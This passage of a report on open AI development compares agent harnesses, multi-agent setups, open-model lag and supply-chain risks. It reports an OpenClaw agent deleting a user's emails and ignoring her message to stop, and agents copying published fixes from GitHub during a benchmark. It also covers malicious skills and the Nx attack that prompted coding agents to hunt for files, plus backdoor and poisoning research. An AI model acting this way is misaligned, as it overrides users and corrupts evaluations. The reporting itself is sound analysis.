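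Open harnesses did as well as Claude Code, the closed one, even with Anthropic's own model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. So open development doesn't seem to be behind on harnesses, at least for repairing code.

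Scores did differ for some combinations of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it didn't let the model continue answers that had reached a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than two points on the larger set. A developer who picks a harness because it did well with one model may get worse results with another.

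Liu and Han gave each harness the same maximum number of steps, but not the same number of tokens. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One reason for the higher cost is that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models on 50 tasks. They found that tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40 between harnesses, while success rates stayed within eight percentage points.

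Other comparisons mostly agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share is probably low because the three models were about equally good. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed a wider range of models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Predictions of an agent's score were off by an average of 18.4 points when they ignored both the model and the harness, 4.9 points when they accounted for only the model, and 4.1 when they accounted for both.

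Stronger models sometimes benefit more from their harnesses than weaker ones do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on questions that require searching and reading files. The prediction, made public beforehand, was that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but at the harder level, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more structured harnesses.

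Bad glue code can also lower a score by far more than a good harness raises it. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses spoiled 13 attempts by using a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the grader's. Models can depend on a particular harness too. In another study Liu and Han cite, models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another.

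A tool can raise a score without making the agent better at the job. When Liu and Han first let agents use the internet, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

### One agent or several

A group of agents can divide up a job, but its members then have to tell each other what they have found. In the largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four kinds of group. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated each other, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct discussion.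 The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34% of the time, several agents working separately 35%, and agents with a coordinator 28%. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of group, the average effect of using several agents instead of one was almost exactly zero.

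Financial analysis, which Tomašev and colleagues used to illustrate patchwork AGI, gained the most from using several agents because they can read filings and news at the same time, without waiting for each other's results. Groups of agents did badly at Minecraft planning because each step depends on the last. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although any one of them could have seen everything at once.

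Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and the groups the same maximum number of rounds of work, which they describe as matched computing, but by their own measurements the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. This strengthens the overall finding that groups did no better on average, since they used more computing. It makes the financial result harder to interpret, because groups with a coordinator used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. If a perfect checker chose among four independent tries by an agent with a 35% success rate, the success rate would rise to 82%. No such checker exists for financial analysis, but the extra tokens could still explain part of the gain.

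Groups tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models exceed that rate on many more tasks than 2025 models did, so the benefit of grouping may shrink. This is only a tendency, and the two programming benchmarks used 20 tasks each, so one task changed a score by five points. The GAIA comparison showed no simple trend either. On the harder questions, a group with a planner, an actor and a rater beat a basic single agent when the model was Claude, but not when it was Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

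Larger groups of agents run into something like Brooks's law. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of different sizes built web applications. Token use per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

### Mixtures of open models

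Open development would benefit greatly if several weaker models could together match a strong one. In 2024 Junlin Wang and colleagues reported that a system of six open-weight models outscored GPT-4o, 65.1% to 57.5%, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares chatbots' answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Each of the six models answered a question, then read all six answers and wrote an improved one, and a final model combined the results. This took more than a dozen model calls per question, while GPT-4o answered once.

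In 2025, Wenzhe Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of answers the same but taking them all from the best open model in the mixture. This scored 6.6 points higher than mixing the models. Adding weaker models increased variety but gave the final model worse answers to work from. Mixing can still help when the models are about equally good and have different strengths. But most of the gain in the 2024 experiment probably came from answering each question many times.

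### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the most popular agent made from such parts, began as a hobby. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, called it his "playground project" on his website, steipete. In November 2025 he published Warelay, a small program for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages. He turned it into an AI assistant and renamed it several times, once after a trademark complaint from Anthropic about the name Clawdbot. It became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

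OpenClaw is a harness that runs on the user's own computer. A user might text it from her phone to ask which tablet she bought for her father, and the model would use OpenClaw's tools to search her email for the receipt. Other tools edit files, run commands and control a web browser. OpenClaw can also start jobs on a schedule, such as checking every morning for messages from a school.

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are mostly written instructions that tell the model how to do a particular job. Anyone can publish a skill in a public registry called ClawHub. OpenClaw's developers did not train the models that do the reasoning. The installer for version 2.0 looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, a key to a paid service, or a model on the user's own machine.

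The project grew fast, and by mid-February it had 10,000 recorded changes from 600 contributors, according to Willison. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that monthly changes rose from 2,151 in December to 16,832 in May, then fell to 7,124 in June. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. Nearly half of all downloads went to the top tenth of skills, and 78% of skills had no stars or comments, so there was little sign that anyone had examined most of them.

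Some failures came from the way the parts worked together. In February a user named Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation to make room, as it should, but the summary left out her instruction to wait, which was the only safeguard. The agent began deleting emails and carried on when she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

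OpenClaw's security record was also poor. *ASTELD* (2026), a case study of the project, counts more than 100 security advisories within five months after it became popular. About 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet, and more than 15,000 of them had known flaws that could let an attacker run commands. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks.

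Skills added another risk, because an agent may follow a malicious instruction as readily as a useful one. ClawHub used three automatic scanners, but Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three checked. In a small sample labelled by two experts, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed human review and the worst caught 22%. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a similar disagreement and notes that attackers reached some installations through a poisoned software package.

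Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, opened in July and employs the project's first full-time staff. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, and it says it wants to be neutral towards all models and laboratories. Steinberger still makes the project's main technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI. The software remains under a permissive licence, and Microsoft has built a product on it.

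Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. It had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and contained more than 16,000 accepted proposals, about half of all the project had ever accepted. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged in the announcement that the volume of work had outgrown both the software's foundations and their release process. They had published 106 releases in 230 days, but then needed nearly seven weeks to finish this one. Even so, the new version left the sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, off by default and stored passwords unencrypted.

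OpenClaw is good evidence that volunteers can quickly build a system that very many people want. It let existing models do things they did not do in a chat window, such as act on a schedule or reply to a user's relative. It is weaker evidence that the assembly made the models more intelligent, because a user who switches to a better model gets a more capable assistant without any change to OpenClaw.

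### Two thousand agents on an open-weight model

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, also makes a coding agent called Prime Agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) is the company's account of how the agent rewrote its own code in Rust. The job took two weeks, more than 2,000 agents and about 229 billion tokens. The agents ran mainly on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

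One agent divided up the work and wrote none of the new program itself. Each piece then went through four others:

1. A planner described what the old program did and how to test the new version.
2. An implementer wrote the code.
3. A reviewer, using a different model, looked for reasons why the code was wrong.
4. A verifier ran the tests on a clean machine.

If the code failed at either of the last two stages, it went back to the implementer. The agents exchanged 16,758 messages, fewer than eight per agent. If every pair had needed to communicate, there would have been about 2.4 million connections. Using one coordinator and well-separated tasks is the same remedy that human teams use for Brooks's law.

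The old program also gave the agents an unusually good way to check their work. They could run both versions with the same inputs and compare the screens character by character. Torvalds had a similar advantage when he copied Unix. Staff had to set up the agents' comparisons, and they found many of the remaining bugs by using the new version themselves.

The rewrite shows what agents can do with a model whose weights are public. But Prime Intellect sells access to the model and to the machines that ran the tests, so it has a reason to present the project favorably. It also didn't report how a smaller group or a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens. Unlike a rewrite, most AI research has no finished program to compare against.

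### AI Potluck and the Gap Map

OpenClaw and Prime Agent each cover only part of what an AI product needs. Current AI wants to make a complete one. It is a partnership of governments, companies and charities that began at a Paris summit in 2025. Its AI Potluck project, announced in summer 2026, is to consist "entirely" of open-source components and belong to no single company or country. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, reports that Current AI has about $400 million so far, out of a planned $2.5 billion over five years.

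O'Reilly thinks the way components fit together matters more than their licences. He recalls that in the 1990s the Apache web server beat products from Netscape and Microsoft because anyone could extend it without asking permission. He likewise wants model, harness and data to be separate, so that users can replace any of them. The harness experiments suggest that this is already practical for coding agents, if someone writes the glue code carefully. He also quotes the engineer Addy Osmani, who says that the people he works with rewrite the harness constantly, but almost none of them change a model's weights. Outsiders are therefore most active in working on the harness, which made little difference to scores in most of the controlled comparisons.

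Current AI has also published a Gap Map to show where open AI needs work. The first version covers 421 products in detail: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). The mapmakers graded products on how open, capable and widely used they are. About 24,000 other projects have no grades yet.

In The Living Library's *Open Source AI Gap Map*, Current AI describes the open projects as "seriously robust, but fragmented, duplicative", and hard to see as a whole. Curtis made much the same complaint about computer vision in 2010. Based on the counts, open datasets and hardware also seem scarcer than open software, though the counts don't measure whether the best datasets and hardware are good enough.

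Current AI would struggle to fund a frontier model for AI Potluck. At the rental price used earlier for training costs, spending its entire $400 million on compute would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the guess for a 2026 frontier model. AI Potluck could be built on a smaller model trained for it, or on weights that a company has already released. If it uses released weights, its abilities will depend largely on how close those weights are to the frontier.

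## How far open models lag, and whether open work speeds up the laboratories

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight models and the frontier as a time lag. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months. They vary this much because researchers use different tests and calculate the lag differently.

### How to compute a lag

Suppose an open-weight model scores S on some test, and T(S) is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S. On day t, the lag is

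t − T(S)

Raschka applied this method to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, which examiners also use. Item response theory works out a candidate's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are, so it can compare candidates who sat different exams.

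Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States, came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same level.

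The lag grows daily and falls only when a better open model is released, so measuring it on a release day understates the average. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its own index of many benchmarks, and got about four months. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this rule, Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released five months earlier. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

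Mozilla used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half of the time. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If it managed twelve-hour tasks, the best open model managed tasks of about seven hours.

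### Why the estimates differ

Other studies measured the lag on particular kinds of test. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold, such as 50%, to when an open model did. It separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions outsiders can't download. The UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

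| Test | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Progress Index | Amazon Ergo at release, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| METR task lengths | Mozilla's report, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
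| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmark scores is the most worrying one for open models. Their developers may tune them more heavily to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. Part of the difference has a less damaging explanation. Private testers often rent open models from outside companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original.

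Amazon (2026) published a stark example when it released Ergo. DeepSWE is a public programming benchmark. The long tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon kept them out of Ergo's training.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 72.6 |

K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.2 on the public test but solved less than a fifth as many of the long tasks. Amazon chose these tasks and had a model to promote, so they may favor Ergo. K3.1 Pro still outscored GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, on them, so its lag there may be only about half a year. Closed models improved so quickly at long tasks that a lag of a few months produced a fivefold difference in score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also distinguishes the lag in time from the difference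 in score. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

Frequent changes of leader also make the lag figures vary sharply. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. If an open model scores just above a former leader, Raschka's method counts its lag from the release of the next leader. If it scores a point lower, the method counts from the former leader's release, typically seven weeks earlier.

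Hacking ability seems to lag slightly more than general ability in Epoch AI's figures, perhaps partly because some developers limit it deliberately. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well as a closed model from June on three simulated networks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less at hacking than it did overall. Overall it resembled GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but at hacking it resembled Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Results for one model are a poor guide to which abilities spread fastest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built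 IKEA furniture.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, who founded a company that runs open models, drew a straight line through open models' lag on one Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026) also showed in *Prediction* that the average lag across 18 benchmarks was nearly flat at just under five months. Coding accounted for much of the apparent progress, since its lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag, on a different index, was 93 days.

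Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. *How far behind are open models*, however, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Both could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, which is usually no longer the best by then. Open developers may be copying each breakthrough faster while the laboratories make further progress.

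### Models that laboratories have not released

All these calculations start from the day a closed model was released to the public, but the laboratory had it earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so an open model that matched GPT-4 a year after its release was about 19 months behind OpenAI. Outsiders rarely know when an unreleased model first reached a given score, so every figure in the table is a lower bound on how long a laboratory had the ability before an open model matched it.

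Open developers hold models back too, though the known delays are short. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test its safeguards. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before anyone could download it. To compare when each side could first build a model of a given ability, researchers would have to add the laboratory's delay to the public lag and subtract the open developer's delay. A long laboratory delay matters most for the claim that open development will reach advanced AI first, because the laboratories might get there months before anyone else knew.

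### Whose achievement the open models are

Companies train all the leading open-weight models. Most of these companies are Chinese, though Amazon has now joined them. Meta, which had been turning towards closed models, has also published an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

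Z.ai made GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, both with little help from outsiders. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces the GLM family to a research group at Tsinghua University, which released the first version in 2021, and credits Z.ai's success mainly to its skill and long experience. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot itself built the software to run and check that training.

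Developers also trained some open models on the answers of closed ones, a method called distillation. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to turn a small Llama model into a passable chatbot called Alpaca. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability on tasks the examples didn't cover.

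Copying written reasoning works much better. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model on reasoning written by its larger model, R1, and the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics contest. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead, the model solved 47%. A developer that is behind can therefore save a great deal of work if it can obtain a stronger model's reasoning.

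In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies' models benefited. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's share would be about 7 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the roughly 15 trillion used in an early stage of training. The exchanges could still matter, because the later stages, where a model learns to reason and use tools, need far fewer examples.

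Distillation trains a model on the answers of another model that already exists, so it can help open models catch up but can't put them ahead.

### Fully open models

Models released with their data and training code are much further behind. In its *Openness Index*, Artificial Analysis grades releases out of 18 points for their weights, licence, methods and data, then converts the total to a score out of 100. Olmo 3 and Apertus score 89 (16 points) and the most closed models score 6 (one point), but the index doesn't measure ability.

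In November 2025 Ai2 reported that its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The Qwen model was already seven months old, though, and had not been at the frontier when it was released. Ai2 also taught Olmo 3 to reason partly with text written by Qwen and DeepSeek models, so even this family depended partly on companies that kept their data private.

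More recent scores are available for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, part of a model family whose training recipe NVIDIA promised to publish, along with all the data it had the right to share. In Amazon's December comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7 on DeepSWE, a programming test, against 77.9 for K3.1 Pro. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the gap was much smaller, 78.7 against 89.0. The near-zero programming score may therefore come partly from a poor fit between the model and the harness. Nemotron 3 Ultra is still much further behind the closed frontier than K3.1 Pro, which trails it by two or three months.

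### Open tools inside the laboratories

Open development might matter more for the tools it gives the laboratories than for its own models. Researchers at Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017. PyTorch records each operation as a program runs, then works backwards through the record to calculate how to change every weight, so a researcher can alter a network's design without working out the new mathematics by hand. OpenAI made PyTorch its main library in 2020 and said the switch had cut the time to try some research ideas from weeks to days.

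That is unusually direct testimony that an open tool sped up a leading laboratory. But OpenAI was comparing PyTorch with the tools it had used before, including TensorFlow, an open-source library from Google. Without PyTorch, OpenAI would probably have kept using another open library or improved one. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX, a library it wrote and then published. So a laboratory can lead without PyTorch if it can afford to build something as good.

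In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, published FlashAttention, a faster program for the attention part of a transformer. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so 8,192 tokens require a table of 67 million comparisons. Earlier programs wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, which took longer than much of the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's faster memory and keeps only running totals. It produces the same result, but a small GPT trained about 1.7 times as fast with it as with NVIDIA's Megatron, a library for large training runs. PyTorch added FlashAttention in 2023, so laboratories could get it by updating PyTorch.

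Others had already published some of the ideas behind FlashAttention. Engineers at NVIDIA described the running totals in 2018, and two Google researchers used a similar method in 2021 to save memory. A laboratory would therefore probably have written something like FlashAttention before long.

Laboratories also use open-source serving engines directly. In August 2024 two engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the open-source engine SGLang to rebuild the system that ran its Grok 2 models. The work took three days and doubled the speed of the smaller Grok 2 model. One of the engineers, Lianmin Zheng, had helped create SGLang. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes that Ergo also runs on SGLang and vLLM. Faster engines help research as well as customers, because a model spends much of its time in reinforcement learning generating attempts at tasks.

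### The contest to train a small GPT

One public contest shows how an idea from hobbyists can end up in a very large model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had published simple code for training a small GPT. In 2024 Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, turned it into a race. Entrants train a model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins.

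| Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better training settings and a newer way to mark word order |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | A new training rule, Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network |
| November 2024 | 5.0 | Cheaper attention over long texts |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Many smaller improvements |

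Entrants have since cut the time further. At $2 per chip per hour, an attempt cost $12 at the start and about 80 cents by January 2025, so anyone could try an idea and time the run to see whether it worked.

Muon was the most important idea to come out of the race. Training produces a table of proposed changes, G, for each table of weights. It is possible to write G as

G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe independent directions of change and Σ holds the strength of each. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon uses an approximation of UVᵀ instead, which gives every direction about equal strength, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

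In February 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about 52% as much compute as the usual training rule to reach the same loss. Moonshot then used a modified version to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with more than a million times the compute of a run in the contest. Jordan joined OpenAI. Closed laboratories were free to adopt Muon, but they seldom reveal which training rules they use, so it is hard to tell how much it has helped them.

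Most tricks from the contest probably matter less at the frontier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements that researchers had published since 2012. Those they tested on small models reduced compute by less than a factor of ten in total. They attributed most of the overall gain to the transformer, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with scale. OpenAI trained its first GPT, a transformer, about a year after Google's researchers published the design. This is the best example of sharing that sped up a rival laboratory, but the design came from a company's research department, not a community of volunteers.

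### Lean and Mathlib

In mathematics, laboratories have come to depend on software built by a community. Lean is an open-source language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2017 its users started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Hundreds of mathematicians, students and programmers have contributed to it, and by 2025 it had well over a million lines.

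A small example shows how the checking works. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. Suppose a = r + r and b = s + s. To prove that a + b is even, the author gives Lean the number r + s, and Lean checks that

a + b = (r + s) + (r + s)

A short program at the centre of Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If the author gets a sign wrong, the check fails. People need to trust only this program and the statement of the theorem, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

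The statement still has to be written carefully, since a model might correctly prove something slightly different from what people wanted. Number theorists had already written one for the Riemann hypothesis. By 2023 Mathlib contained a definition of the zeta function, ζ, and the hypothesis itself, which says that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Anyone checking a proof years later could compare its conclusion with that statement.

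On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than twenty working years to read at one line every ten seconds. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which appeared on 25 November. OpenAI had used Lean the month before to check its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve.

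Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took much longer to confirm. After about four years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project that finished checking it by computer in 2014. Lean clearly confirmed the Riemann proof much faster than a team of referees could have.

It is less clear whether Lean made AI advance faster. Models can learn from Lean because it checks their proofs automatically. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained on Lean problems, helped reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language. Lean was therefore not essential for that level of ability, but it may have become more useful for longer proofs, where a single hidden mistake can ruin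 months of work.

The laboratories can also overtake the community in its own field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started an open project in 2024 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, with funding for five years. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days.

### What would have happened without the open version

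A tool can be very useful to a laboratory and barely change when advanced AI arrives. The difference depends on how long the laboratory would have gone without it. If a tool makes research s times as fast, and the laboratory would have had its own version d months later, the head start is roughly

(s − 1) × d

If an open kernel speeds up a laboratory's research by 20%, and the laboratory would otherwise have written its own within six months, the open version puts the laboratory about 1.2 months ahead. If the laboratory would have switched to another open tool straight away, the head start is close to zero, however many people use the kernel.

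For most single tools, d looks short. FlashAttention had close predecessors, and PyTorch had rivals. Lean had open alternatives, including HOL Light and Isabelle, which Hales used, and Metamath, which OpenAI used in 2020 for its first theorem-proving system. Mathlib would have been harder to replace, because it holds years of specialists' work and models learned to write Lean partly by training on it.

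Removing all open software at once would have done far more harm. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. Anthropic spent more than twice that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so it could now afford to do this. New companies and the academics who revived neural networks could not have afforded it. Shared tools may therefore have sped up progress at the frontier mainly by letting more laboratories start. xAI, for instance, was little more than a year old when it rebuilt its serving system around SGLang.

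Coding agents are making software easier to replace. Prime Intellect's agents rewrote an entire program in two weeks, with the old version to check against. As agents improve, laboratories will be able to write their own versions of tools faster, so open tools will save them less time. Published ideas such as Muon may keep their value longer, because agents may take much longer to find an idea nobody has shared than to copy a working program.

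## Whether AI built from shared components can be secured and regulated

A company that trains its own model and runs it on its own chips can test the whole system, repair it and switch it off. When a system combines pieces from many makers, each maker can check its own piece, but there may be nobody responsible for the whole. Closed laboratories partly share this problem, because they build on PyTorch and many smaller packages that outsiders maintain.

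### How an attack on one component spreads

A dependency normally runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it. If an agent harness installs package B, and B installs package C, whoever controls C can read any file the harness can read. The person who installed the harness may never have heard of C. Suppose a system has n packages and attackers take over each one with probability p in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is

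1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 packages and a risk of 0.1% for each, that comes to 18%.

A 2024 attack on OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, went through xz, a set of file-compression tools maintained by one volunteer, Lasse Collin. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent Collin useful changes for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was slow and urged him to share control. He did, and in February Jia Tan released a version of xz containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. OpenSSH does not itself need xz, but several versions of Linux had connected it to another program, systemd, whose library loaded xz.

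Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so reading the repository would not have revealed the whole attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing PostgreSQL, began investigating because logins took half a second longer than usual. He found the backdoor in March, and could trace the fault because he had the source code. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

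In March 2026 attackers reached AI software through LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. Harnesses such as OpenHands use it. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated build process, which apparently let the attackers steal the password for publishing new versions. The attackers then published two malicious versions that collected passwords and keys. One developer noticed when a mistake in the malicious code used up his computer's memory. He had LiteLLM only because a plug-in for his code editor depended on it.

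Attackers can also use a victim's own AI tools in an attack. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs, looked for coding agents on the victim's computer and prompted them to search the computer for valuable files.

Developers can reduce these risks by specifying the exact version of every dependency and waiting a few days before accepting a new version. But waiting also delays security fixes.

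Weights can carry backdoors as well, and nobody can find those by reading the weights. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A year later, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and that this number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion weights. Gibberish does little harm, and more dangerous behaviour may take more documents, but the result is worrying for any community that collects training data from strangers.

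### The PHP flaws of October 2026

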